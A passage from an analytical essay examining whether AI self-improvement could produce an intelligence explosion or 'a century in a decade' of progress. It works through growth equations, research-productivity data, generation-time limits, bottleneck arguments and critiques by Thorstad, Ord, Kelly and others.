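| Closeness to the truth | None in itself | Some, if they answer open questions | A large gain on questions that Newton's theory also answers |
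| Accumulated knowledge | Some, about which methods work | A thousand pieces, however trivial | A gain, if Newton's theory counts as approximate knowledge |
| Problems solved | A gain, if cost counts as a problem | Depends on the problems | New solutions, minus new difficulties |
| Understanding | None, unless someone grasps why the method works | Depends on what they explain | A large gain |
| Kuhn's puzzle-solving | Normal science | Usually normal science | A revolution |

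The first advance has the clearest speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance falls roughly threefold a year. If that continued for ten years, the same performance would need about 59,000 times less computation. This figure makes sense without agreement on what science is for, because computation has a unit and the level of performance is fixed. Most of the five accounts also treat this advance as the least scientific.

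Theorems are easy to count, but their number is a poor measure of progress. A computer can print "1 + 1 = 2", "1 + 2 = 3" and so on indefinitely, and on a simple reading of Bird's account each line is another piece of knowledge. AI-written mathematics makes this a practical problem, because the number of correct proofs could grow much faster than the number anyone wants. Theorems are also a test for the truthlikeness view. Rowbottom, in *Scientific Progress Without Increasing Verisimilitude*, argues that science can progress while its theories get no closer to the truth. In his thought experiment, physicists already have the most truthlike theory possible but carry on deriving predictions from it. Niiniluoto answers that each new prediction solves a new problem. That seems fair, but he then has to count problems, which was Laudan's difficulty.

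Counting publications has the same weakness, since papers contribute different amounts. Nicholas Rescher suggested a correction, "Rousseau's Law", which says that the number of important publications is the square root of the total. A hundredfold increase, from 10,000 papers to a million, would then raise the number of important ones only tenfold, from 100 to 1,000. The example shows that a speed-up can be much smaller when only important results are counted. But Niiniluoto calls the law merely an alleged regularity, and there is no particular reason to expect it to hold for papers written by machines.

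Relativity is progress on almost any account, and it retains Newton's mechanics as a limiting case. But nobody can say how many theorems or years of ordinary physics it was worth. Most of these accounts give us a way to judge that relativity was an improvement, but to claim that a century of progress could happen in a decade, we also need to judge how much progress each improvement represents.

### The charge of Whig history

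Historians have a different worry, about the record people use to judge how fast science has progressed. In *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931), Herbert Butterfield attacked the habit of telling British history as an inevitable advance towards Protestant freedom. Later historians made the same complaint about histories of science that go from one correct idea to the next. Butterfield thought the problem could arise when a historian abridged many specialist studies into one short story, even without biased use of the sources, and work that led nowhere is the easiest to cut.

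Jordan uses the bicycle as an example. Its history looks like a neat line of ancestors when traced back from the present, but following it forwards from the late nineteenth century shows many odd machines for different riders. Sporting cyclists wanted large wheels for speed, elderly riders wanted to be near the ground, and women wanted a machine that didn't catch their dresses. He concludes that science is a branching tree on which most branches are dead ends.

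MacAskill and Moorhouse's list of the century's advances is certainly abridged, and Kurzweil's lists of technological milestones can be criticized for the same reason. But this criticism only partly applies to the thought experiment. The list includes fascism and biological weapons, so it hardly describes steady improvement, and MacAskill and Moorhouse don't claim that the accelerated decade would be better or worse than a normal century. A constant bias might also cancel out. If historians always left out nine-tenths of what happened, they could still notice that the remaining tenth was arriving ten times as fast.

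The list of results was chosen in hindsight. People living through the accelerated decade would see many new results without knowing which of them belonged on such a list. They would have to compare all the results of their own time with a selection from the past, so the present would look busier even if nothing had sped up.

### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves used the unevenness of science against Kurzweil in their 2011 article, *The Singularity Isn't Near*, which argued that human-level AI was unlikely by 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they reasoned that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that to get the software, people must understand the brain in detail, duplicate it, or create something equivalent from scratch. Duplicating a brain would also require understanding, because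 a scan doesn't reveal how the parts behave.

The more we understand, the harder it becomes to understand more. Allen and Greaves called this the "complexity brake". Their example, quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), is that closer study of the brain keeps revealing more variation among neurons. They expected the remaining route, building AI from scratch, to need new theories and probably whole research approaches incommensurate with what people then believed. Such breakthroughs come irregularly, so we couldn't predict them by extending a smooth curve of past progress.

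Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, objected that people can model and simulate systems they don't understand. Allen and Greaves now look wrong on this point, because language models learned to answer sophisticated questions without anyone first working out how the brain does so. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how OpenAI's GPT-2 produced grammatical but essentially meaningless text, while GPT-4, about four years later, could answer sophisticated questions about science and law. They attribute the change to between 100,000 and a million times as much "effective" training computation, a measure that counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware.

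The claim about incommensurate approaches is harder to judge. Most AI researchers in 2011 did not expect to produce conversational AI by training large neural networks on huge amounts of text. That approach could be called the revolution that Allen and Greaves said was needed, except that it came quickly. If no present measure shows how far away the next paradigm is, it might be two years away or forty. AI Impacts similarly argues that Allen and Greaves described progress as slow and the distance as great, but that without comparable measures of both, nobody can infer that AI will miss a particular date.

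### Progress on a measurable target

Defenders of the explosion argument can reply that they don't need a theory of scientific progress. Good's loop is about machines, and engineers can improve machines if they have a measurable target. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a version of the loop, a "software feedback loop", that runs on better algorithms and training methods without additional hardware. Whether the gains would keep up depends on research productivity, but a gain such as "the same performance for a third of the computation" means the same thing in every round.

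Such targets can also remain usable after a scientific revolution. A steam train and a jet aircraft share very little engineering, but anyone can compare how long they take to get from Paris to Rome. Researchers could similarly compare today's language models with a completely different future system by giving both the same jobs and recording the cost and the success rate. Anyone who accepts the comparison of journey times should therefore think that Kuhn's revolutions are no objection to measuring progress in AI, since incommensurable theories can produce comparable products.

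The bicycle suggests that the trouble instead comes from aiming at a single measure. An engineer paid only for speed would have kept enlarging the front wheel until it outgrew the rider's legs. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert writes that AI companies treat the popular benchmarks as training goals and pay for new training data that looks practically identical to the test questions. A score that rises sharply within a year may therefore be a poor guide to performance on tasks that nobody was aiming at. Lambert regards the falling cost of reaching a given score as a normal technological process, in which people become extremely efficient at something they already know how to do.

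Lambert also doubts that optimising narrow signals produces the larger ideas, such as the decision to train GPT-3, or to scale up reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to get the reasoning model o1. This objection is more serious, because a score that measures the improvement once such an idea exists may not help anyone find the next one. In 2025 Lambert expected AI research to get easier and faster without runaway acceleration, but one can accept the objection without accepting that forecast.

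The reply mostly works for the conclusion that AI systems will improve at an accelerating rate. It gives that claim a clear meaning and a way to test it, but it doesn't show that the measured ability is the one needed for the next round of improvement, or that the current approach will last long enough for an explosion.

### From better machines to faster science

The reply is much weaker when applied to science in general. Individual fields do have measurable targets, and AI has already hit one of them. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experimental methods would have needed 80 years to produce what AlphaFold produced in one. Progress on that target was much faster than a century in a decade, but biology as a whole did not move forward by 80 years. As they acknowledge, AlphaFold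 doesn't fully explain why a protein folds as it does, and its predictions leave out details that experiments reveal and that are essential to how drugs work.

In their calculations, MacAskill and Moorhouse measure overall progress by growth in total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. They take its normal growth to be about 1.25% a year. A century at that rate multiplies productivity by about 3.5, and doing the same in a decade would take growth of about 13% a year. This measure gives progress a rate that doesn't depend on how many scientific revolutions happen.

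But it is a rate of economic improvement. Productivity can rise because firms finally adopt an old idea, and a great discovery may not raise it for decades. GPS, which is on MacAskill and Moorhouse's list, depends on corrections from relativity, but engineers built it long after Einstein published the theory. Theorems also add nothing to productivity until someone uses them. This is hard to reconcile with the suggestion that mathematics and other theoretical fields could make up for a standstill in medicine, since they could do so only if their results raised productivity enough within the same ten years.

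"A century in a decade" therefore combines two claims. The first is about productivity, and it is clear enough that it could be false. The second is about all the discoveries and ideas that people would otherwise have had by 2125, and nobody has said how to weight them, so it is not yet definite enough to be true or false. Evidence for the first claim is not necessarily evidence for the second, and neither follows from AI systems' rapid improvement on their own benchmarks.

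MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that governments should prepare for a period of very rapid change. They compare such a period to a century of normal technological change in which people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. A few inventions as consequential as the atomic bomb, arriving within a few years of each other, would be enough to leave institutions with similarly little time to respond. We can name and count such inventions without deciding how much progress they add up to, so the case for preparing doesn't depend on measuring total progress.

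## From research effort to a growth equation

How fast such inventions arrived would depend on how much research the machines could do and how much research each improvement took. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom divides the first by the second. As Thorstad presents it, his formula is

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the optimization power needed to raise intelligence by one point. If designers supply 100 units of optimization power a year and each point of intelligence requires 20, intelligence rises by 5 points a year.

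To predict anything from the formula, we need to know how optimization power and recalcitrance change as machines improve. Bostrom supposes that a machine's optimization power is proportional to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially, though perhaps slowly. To get hyperbolic growth, he also supposes that recalcitrance falls as 1/I. A machine twice as intelligent then applies twice the optimization power to a problem half as hard, so it improves four times as fast.

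The model in which intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months depends on this assumption. Its figures come from supposing that outside effort alone had been doubling intelligence every 18 months, and that the machine then begins to contribute as much as its designers do.

Bostrom cites Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, as evidence that recalcitrance falls. If capacity kept doubling while effort stayed roughly constant, each extra unit of capacity must have become easier to add. Thorstad replies that hardware capacity is not intelligence, and that effort was far from constant. Both replies are correct, but we also need to know how much effort rose compared with capacity. An equation that has separate terms for effort and capacity helps us work this out.

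### Two brakes on research

Economists have such an equation for human researchers. In some influential growth models of the early 1990s, the growth rate of technology was proportional to the number of researchers, so doubling their number would permanently double the growth rate. In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995), the economist Charles Jones argued that the record of the industrialized countries contradicted this prediction. He proposed a model with weaker returns. In the notation that Ord uses, its central equation is

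dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β).

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is the amount it rises per year, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for how productive they are.

The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort, as when two teams make the same discovery, and for the time large projects lose to coordination. Doubling the number of researchers doubles progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.5 if λ is 0.6.

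The exponent β (beta) allows for ideas getting harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives a percentage growth rate of δ × L^λ / A^β. If β is 0.4 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of technology cuts the growth rate by about 24%.

This second brake is the net result of two opposing effects. Past discoveries make today's researchers more effective, but researchers also tend to find the most obvious ideas first (Jones 2004, *Growth and Ideas*). When β is between 0 and 1, a researcher adds more to technology each year than a predecessor did, but the addition is a smaller percentage of existing technology. The absolute amount falls only when β is above 1. So "ideas are getting harder to find" can mean that each researcher's percentage contribution is falling even while the absolute contribution grows.

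With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows but never stops. Steady exponential growth requires ever more researchers, and its long-run rate is λ/β times the rate at which their number grows. If λ is 0.6, β is 0.4 and the number of researchers rises by 2% a year, technology grows by 3% a year. Jones traces this to population growth, because a larger population has "more Mozarts and Newtons". Populations grow slowly, and no technology can yet produce trained human researchers quickly.

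### Replacing the researchers with software

It is much easier to add researchers if they are programs. Ord describes a model by Tom Davidson and colleagues in which AI does research as well as people do, and A stands for the computational efficiency of the AI. If a program needs half as much computing as before, the same computers can run twice as many copies. The amount of research labour is therefore

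L = C × A,

where C is the computing power available for the research. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β).

If C stays constant, then δ × C^λ is also a constant, which we can call k. The equation becomes

dA/dt = k × A^r, where r = 1 + λ − β.

This r is the returns parameter. A 1% rise in efficiency supplies 1% more research labour, which increases effective research input by about λ% after accounting for duplicated work. The same rise also makes the next percentage gain about β% harder. Percentage growth therefore speeds up if λ is greater than β, which puts r above 1, and slows down if λ is less than β, which puts r below 1.

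The model avoids some of the problems with measuring intelligence because it uses computation, which has a unit and a true zero. But it no longer describes an intelligence explosion. Ord calls it an efficiency explosion or, more precisely, a labour explosion, because it produces more and more researchers who don't have to be more intelligent than the first ones. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since the AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. That seems reasonable, but only if the rest of the model is right. The model assumes that AI does all of the research, that λ and β never change, and that nothing else slows the research, such as a shortage of computing power or slow experiments.

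### A worked example

Suppose that λ is 0.6, that capability starts at 1, and that k is 1 per year. For any r other than 1, the solution after t years is

A = (1 + (1 − r) × t)^(1/(1−r)),

and when r is exactly 1, it is ordinary exponential growth, e^t. Here are the results for three values of β.

| β | r | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 4 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.05 | 98 | 3,125 | Unbounded |
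| 0.6 | 1.0 | 2.72 | 20 | 55 | 148 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.49 | 10 | 19 | 32 |

In the first row, capability doubles in just under eight months, and each later doubling takes about 13% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into five years. In the second row, every doubling takes a little over eight months. In the third, the first doubling takes about nine months, and each later one takes about 15% longer than the one before.

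After a year, the highest figure across the rows is only 23% above the lowest, a difference that few measures of AI capability are accurate enough to detect reliably. After four years, the highest is 165 times the lowest.

Progress in the third row is also fast by ordinary standards, since a 32-fold improvement in five years would transform most industries. While r determines the shape of the curve, k determines its pace, so with a k of 10 the same improvement would take six months. Someone who worries about how quickly society can adapt should therefore care about both numbers, and shouldn't be reassured by an r of 0.8 alone.

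### How far has research productivity fallen?

Thorstad argues that nearly every kind of research becomes less productive as it goes on, and gives figures for drugs, crops and chips. In the 1950s, each billion inflation-adjusted dollars spent on drug research led to more than forty drugs approved by the US regulator, compared with fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, but growth in crop yields fell by 15%, so each dollar bought a little over half as much growth as before.

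The figure for chips comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), which defines research productivity as a growth rate divided by the number of researchers. For chips, the growth rate is that of Moore's law, about 35% a year. The paper estimates the number of researchers by dividing the relevant research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers by the average earnings of college graduates, which gives the number of people the money could have hired. That number rose 18-fold from 1971 to 2014 while the growth rate stayed about the same, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year.

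The exact figure depends on which spending counts. A narrower measure gives an eightfold fall, and counting only Intel and its rival AMD gives a 352-fold fall. The 352-fold figure is a poor guide to the difficulty of the problem because it partly reflects Intel's growth. In 1971 the company accounted for just 0.4% of the research spending that Bloom and colleagues found. They acknowledge that missing some of the early spending would exaggerate the fall, but an error would have to be enormous to remove an 18-fold difference, and they found declines almost everywhere else they looked. Productivity in research on seed yields fell by about 5% a year, and research productivity across the US economy has fallen 41-fold since the 1930s.

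So the case that β is greater than zero is very good. Thorstad adds that machines can't avoid this problem by being better researchers, because the easy discoveries run out no matter who makes them.

### Why a fall is not enough

However, research productivity falls in all three rows of the table, including the one in which capability explodes. When capability in the first row has risen a thousandfold, there is a thousand times as much research labour, but duplication reduces its effect to 63 times the original. Percentage gains are also 16 times as hard to find, so capability grows four times as fast as it did at the start. Because a thousand times the labour produces four times the growth, research productivity as Bloom and colleagues measure it has fallen 250-fold.

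In the third row, a thousandfold rise in capability brings the same 63-fold increase in useful research, but percentage gains become 251 times as hard, so growth is a quarter as fast as at the start. The two cases differ only in how much harder percentage gains become compared with the growth of labour.

Thorstad writes that even a small decline in research productivity would become very large when "compounded over many cycles of self-improvement". This is true, but the labour supply compounds over the same cycles, so the decline outweighs the growth in labour only if β is larger than λ.

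We can estimate β/λ for chips. When growth is steady, the extra research effort exactly offsets the extra difficulty, so λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of capability. Effort grew by 6.8% a year and chip density by 35%, so β/λ is 6.8/35, or about 0.19. An explosion requires only that this ratio be below 1, and even the measure based on Intel and AMD gives about 0.39.

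The same calculation may be more intuitive without exponents. Chip density doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, which multiplied it by about three million. Keeping up that pace took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. If chips had been doing the research, a chip with about three million times as many transistors would have had to do only 18 times as much of it. That doesn't sound demanding, especially since a larger computer can run more copies of the same program.

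This also affects the dispute about Bostrom's formula. Bostrom defines recalcitrance as the effort required for each additional *unit*. By that definition, the recalcitrance of hardware fell by a factor of about 165,000, because each doubling added twice as many transistors as the one before. Thorstad concludes that it was rising, but the 18-fold figure he relies on is the increase in effort per *doubling*. Recalcitrance fell roughly as 1/I^0.8, where I is the number of transistors. Bostrom assumed 1/I, which overstates the fall, but the corrected version still gives hyperbolic growth, with an r of about 1.8.

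These points don't make an r of 1.8 a good forecast, because it assumes that research labour rises in proportion to the number of transistors. Thorstad's other objection, that hardware is not intelligence, is a serious challenge to that assumption. If labour rose only as the fifth root of the number of transistors, a three-million-fold increase in transistors would supply about 20 times as much labour, barely enough to keep growth steady. Chip research also needs factories and equipment, which extra copies of a program don't provide.

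Chips may be an unusually favourable case, too. Bloom and colleagues find that research effort in the US economy grew by 4.3% a year. If productivity grew by about 1.25% a year, a typical figure, then β/λ for the whole economy is roughly 3.4, far above the threshold. We can't tell from the drug and crop figures which case is more typical, because they don't include a measure of capability that we could use to work out how much AI labour the improvements could have supplied. To assess a loop that runs on better AI software, we need the ratio for AI software, and several newer versions of the argument rely on estimates of it.

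### When the brakes get stronger

So far β has been constant. There is no particular reason why it should be, and Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, lets the difficulty of research change as AI approaches the limits of a given approach. He borrows an idea from epidemiology, the reproduction number, which is the number of new infections that each infection causes. His version is

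R = χ × a / σ.

The gain, a, is how strongly an improvement in AI would raise the productivity of later research. The fraction χ (chi) is how much of that gain survives the development process, including testing and human review. The hardness, σ (sigma), is how quickly further research becomes harder. If R is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later cycles, and if R is below 1, the effect dies away.

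If χ is 1 and the other terms are constant, R is λ/β, so the three rows of the table have reproduction numbers of 1.5, 1 and 0.75. But R can also change over time. Burtsev gives an example in which capability x, measured on a logarithmic scale, has a limit of 1 and the hardness is 2/(1 − x). If χ × a is fixed at 3, R starts at 1.5, drops to 1 when capability is a third of the way to the limit, and reaches 0.75 at the halfway point. A single process can therefore start out like the first row and end up like the third. Burtsev doesn't treat the limit as final, because a new approach to AI might raise it and start the acceleration again.

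He also extends the model to several laboratories that learn from each other. Suppose each of two laboratories has a reproduction number of 0.7 from its own improvements and 0.4 from the other's. Neither would accelerate alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. This makes it harder to check whether a particular company is close to an explosion.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

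Ord questions this equation in a paper published in August 2026. The equation assumes that A is raised to a constant power, which is convenient because a single number can then describe any outcome from stagnation to explosion. Under this assumption, however, all growth faster than exponential must reach infinity at a finite date, which is an odd consequence.

Ord replaces the power with an unspecified function, so that dA/dt = f(A). Growth eventually outruns every exponential if f(A)/A increases without limit. Reaching infinity is harder. The time taken to climb a small distance dA is dA/f(A), so the time taken to climb from the starting level A₀ all the way up is

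t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity.

Capability reaches infinity at a finite date only if this total is finite. (In both cases f(A) also has to stay positive, or growth stops on the way.)

Some functions pass the first test and fail the second. Ord's main example is

dA/dt = A × log(A).

The percentage growth rate is log(A), which keeps rising, so A eventually grows faster than any exponential. But the integral that gives the time A takes to become infinite is itself infinite, so A stays finite at every date. A grows as a double exponential, which is an exponential whose exponent also grows exponentially.

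This could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each became slightly more productive as A grew, in proportion to the logarithm of A. Ord later found that Kurzweil had proposed the same equation for the same reason. Although Kurzweil is closely associated with the word "singularity", he thought a mathematical singularity unlikely, because it is hard to see how a finite world could contain infinite knowledge.

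Growth can be fast even if it never reaches infinity in finite time. If A starts at 2.72 and the rate constant is 1 per year, growth at a rate of A^1.2 (the power law) brings A to about 2,000 after three years, while growth at a rate of A × log(A), which is double exponential, brings it to about 530 million. The power law reaches infinity about five weeks after the end of the fourth year and the double exponential never does, but by then the difference would matter little to anyone living through it.

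Ord concedes that in this kind of model the zone between exponential growth and infinity is narrow. Even mild duplication of effort, or ideas getting slightly harder to find, could push growth out of it. The more important lesson is probably that researchers can't tell whether the integral is finite without making an assumption about f(A). The answer depends on f(A) at every level of capability up to infinity, and they can measure it over only a limited range. Ord would count several years of r above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, but r might change at the next level. Growth rates of 10%, 20% and 30% in successive months don't settle it either, because a growth rate that rises by the same amount every month never becomes infinite.

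The choice of scale matters less when growth reaches infinity. A logarithmic scale can make exponential growth look linear, but it can't remove an infinity, because a quantity and its logarithm go to infinity together. With some other pairs of measures, one can become infinite while the other stays finite. METR's time horizon, for example, could in principle become infinite, but Ord points out that this would mean only that the system was perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test. The system could still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples.

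### The length of one loop

These equations all treat improvement as continuous, as if each gain in capability immediately sped up research. Real AI systems improve in steps, because researchers have to design, train and test each new system before it can contribute to the next one. Ord calls the length of each step the generation time, and it matters more than the returns.

In the first row of the table, where r is 1.2, the continuous equation reaches infinity after five years. The result is finite if a new system arrives only once a year and each year's progress depends on the capability of the system available at the start of that year. Capability then goes from 1 to 2, 4.3, 10, 26 and 76 over the same five years. Growth still speeds up, with the yearly multiple rising from 2 to 2.9.

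Steeper returns wouldn't change this. If every loop takes a year, only five fit in five years. Each adds a finite amount, however large, so their sum is finite. As long as loops have some minimum length, even a second, capability can't become infinite in a finite time.

So the machines can complete infinitely many loops in a finite time only if the loops shorten quickly enough. Halving the length each time, as in Chalmers's speed explosion, is quick enough. But if the loops take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit. The machines would complete about 12,000 loops in the first ten years, and only a finite number in any finite time.

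Ord proves that capability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

- the lengths of all the loops add up to a finite time;
- the gains from all the loops add up without limit.

Exceeding one condition by a wide margin can't make up for failing the other. Adding a single point of capability per loop is enough if the loops shorten fast enough; otherwise, no gain per loop is enough. The speed explosion meets both conditions because it assumes that the loops shorten fast enough.

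Generation time, the length of one loop, is easily confused with doubling time, the time capability takes to double. A loop that takes one second and doubles capability has the same doubling time as one that takes two seconds and quadruples it. If loops of a fixed length bring larger and larger gains, the doubling time falls towards zero, and a graph of capability would look very much as if it were approaching infinity. But capability doesn't reach infinity in a finite time, because only a finite number of loops can be completed in that time.

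Burtsev reaches a compatible result with a different model, which is continuous but has a delay before each improvement speeds up research. For a given reproduction number R, adding research effort makes improvements build on each other faster, but a small extra gain can multiply by at most R in each development cycle. With an R of 1.5 and two cycles a year, the limit is a factor of 2.25 a year, however many researchers there are.

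### What stops the loops from shrinking

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. AI can improve AI through many loops, which vary enormously in length. Designing a successor to the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. Designing a better method of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, takes months. Redesigning a scaffold, the software that surrounds a model and lets it use tools, can take seconds.

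Relying on the shortest loops would have limited effect, because they cover only a tiny part of what makes an AI good at research. An agent could repeatedly redesign its own scaffold, and might get somewhat better each time, but the underlying model would stay the same. Ord expects such gains to run out quickly, after which further progress would have to come from the slower loops. AI might shorten these by a large factor, but he expects each to take some minimum time to yield an improvement.

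This is a judgement about how engineering works, not a theorem, and Ord doesn't calculate how low the floor is. But it's plausible, because anyone who disagrees has to believe that at least one loop can shrink forever while still producing unlimited gains. That is much harder to defend than the claim that r is above 1. Ord suggests that governments might require the leading AI companies to report their generation times, particularly for pretraining and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

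If the loops can't shrink below some minimum length, growth is linear when every loop adds the same amount and exponential when every loop adds the same percentage. Ord finds the second possibility quite plausible, and describes how an explosion might then go. Capability first grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over the work, the loops get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. When the loops can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again, but at the pace of machines. Eventually capability levels off, possibly far below the limits of intelligence itself, perhaps because the hardware or the training data can't support anything better.

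Growth in the middle of this sequence could still be extremely fast. If each loop improves capability by 10% and takes a year, capability rises by 10% a year. If the loops shrink to a month and stay there, capability roughly triples every year. If they shrink to a week and stay there, it rises about 142-fold a year. Ord adds that even if the curve kept the same shape, AI that made research ten times as fast would bring a decade of human progress every year, along with many of the dangers people associate with an explosion.

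## Does better thinking bring faster discovery?

A thousand extra AI researchers would be useful only if a shortage of researchers is holding research back. Good assumed that it is, and growth equations that turn every gain in efficiency into more research labour depend on the same assumption. Some critics reply that knowledge comes from observation and experiment, which take time and equipment however clever the researcher is. Others think that communities make discoveries, using tools and institutions that took centuries to develop, so better individual minds would add little.

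### Thinkism

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, named this assumption "thinkism" in a 2008 essay of that title on The Technium. He uses the term for the mistaken idea that intelligence alone can solve problems. He was responding to a scenario in which a superhuman AI solves a protein-folding problem within hours, emails orders to online laboratories, and two days later receives the parts of a device that builds nanotechnology. Kelly predicts that "not much" would happen the day after such an AI appears.

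He argues that thinking alone will not reveal how cells age, because the data don't exist yet and the experiments take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times as smart as today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A simulated cell might run very fast, but researchers would still have to check it against real cells, which would change no faster than they do now.

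AlphaFold is a partial test of whether better thinking brings faster discovery. It got far more out of the existing data than biologists had, but it learned from protein structures that experimenters had spent decades working out, so better thinking alone would not have been enough.

Kelly accepts that a superhuman AI would speed up science, and hopes that it would do so significantly. He objects only to the idea of instant results, so he could agree that a decade of biology might take two years. His examples also come from biology and physics, whereas Good's loop needs only AI research, where most experiments run on computers and don't have to wait for biological processes. In a shorter version, The Technium's *The Thinkism Fallacy*, he lists data, experience and creativity as other things that solve problems, though most people would call creativity a kind of thinking.

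*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, gives examples of discoveries that could have been made earlier if someone had thought of them. The Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but nobody is known to have flown one until 1783. This suggests that a lack of materials did not cause the delay. We can't tell from this example whether the Romans lacked a cleverer engineer or a society in which engineers tried such things.

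The reply also lists four ways to get through experiments sooner: run each one faster, run it more efficiently, run many at once, or choose better ones. A more intelligent researcher might learn from ten experiments what another would learn from a thousand. The reply's historical example is the Second World War, when it estimates that innovation ran at three or four times the earlier rate, though it calls this figure subjective. Governments were also putting large amounts of money and materials into research at the time, so we can't tell from this example how much of the gain came from thinking.

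### How much can a mind get from the same data?

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, applies a similar idea to self-improvement. He argues that getting more intelligent involves getting better at prediction, so if machines can't easily improve their predictions, there will be no explosion. He models prediction with Bayes' rule:

P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D).

Here P(H) is the prior, or how probable the hypothesis H seemed before the data D came in, and P(H|D) is how probable it should seem afterwards. A system that uses this rule can improve in four ways.

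- It can calculate more accurately, but never more accurately than perfectly.
- It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- It can start from a better prior. But a prior is what the system believes before it has any evidence, so Benthall thinks it has no intelligent way to choose a better one.
- It can get better data. This has no obvious limit, but the system has to interact with the world to do it.

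Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and someone wants to know whether it has that bias or is fair. Even a perfect reasoner needs about 150 tosses, on average, before the evidence favours the right answer by 20 to 1, because thinking harder about the first ten tosses can't replace the evidence from later ones.

Benthall also adapts Bostrom's formula. If recalcitrance rises linearly with intelligence, as optimization power does, then intelligence eventually grows by a constant number of points per year. Rising data costs could have this effect.

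But the limits on calculation may be very far away. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of a coin that lands heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails, and so on. A simple rule that counts past results will settle on a one-in-three chance of heads, while a person with the same data will spot the pattern and predict almost every toss.

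Existing AI systems were not near the limits either. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that better algorithms reduced the training needed to match one measure of GPT-2's performance by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Any improvement in hardware added to that gain.

A shortage of data does limit progress, but how much depends on the field. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) projects that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of AI progress. In mathematics and coding, developers now get around this by having models attempt problems and learn from whether the answers are right. An AI system doing AI research can likewise change a training method and observe the result, but in biology it may have to wait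 for slower and noisier results. Benthall says that his argument is not decisive. It is weakest for AI research, which is the kind of research that Good's loop requires.

### The part that won't speed up

Thorstad has a more general version of the objection, which he credits to the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If nine-tenths of a process can speed up but the rest can't, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law. Let p be the share of the time that can speed up, and s be how many times faster that share becomes. Then

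overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If one part of a process takes 90% of the time, making that part ten times as fast makes the whole process 5.3 times as fast. Making it a thousand times as fast makes the whole process only 9.9 times as fast, because the remaining 10% takes as long as before. Thorstad concludes that a fast and sustained explosion requires machines to overcome every major bottleneck.

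A tenfold speed-up would still be very large, and the ceiling might rise. In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), some research tasks can only be done by humans, but the share of such tasks shrinks as AI improves. If the share of work that cannot be sped up falls from a tenth to a twentieth, the maximum speed-up rises from tenfold to twentyfold. The model leaves out computing power for experiments, though the paper accepts that it could be a bottleneck. Chan and colleagues say nobody has the data to tell which tasks will stay hard to automate.

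In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times as fast, but who have to use ordinary computers. He guesses that progress might be 50 times as fast. He also guesses that giving today's researchers processors a thousand times as fast would speed up progress by at most a factor of five.

Under Amdahl's law, a speedup of 50 from faster thinking requires thinking to take up about 98% of the time, while a speedup of five from faster processors requires computing to take up 80%. The law therefore can't produce both 50 and anything close to five. But the guesses are compatible if researchers can substitute thinking for computing. Yudkowsky expects the fast researchers to run less ambitious experiments because they would not want to wait for the large ones. So we need to know how far thinking can replace computing.

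### Researchers or chips

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this by estimating the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), between research labour and computing power. It describes how easily one can replace the other. (Burtsev's hardness has the same symbol but is unrelated.) If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes; if it is below 1, they are complements, and adding more of one without the other eventually stops helping.

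The calculation below uses Whitfill and Wu's formula to show how useful research effort changes when labour rises a thousandfold and computing power stays the same. It gives the two inputs equal weight at the start.

| σ | Effort after a thousandfold rise in labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 330 times | None |
| 1 | 32 times | None |
| 0.893 | 16 times | 325 times |
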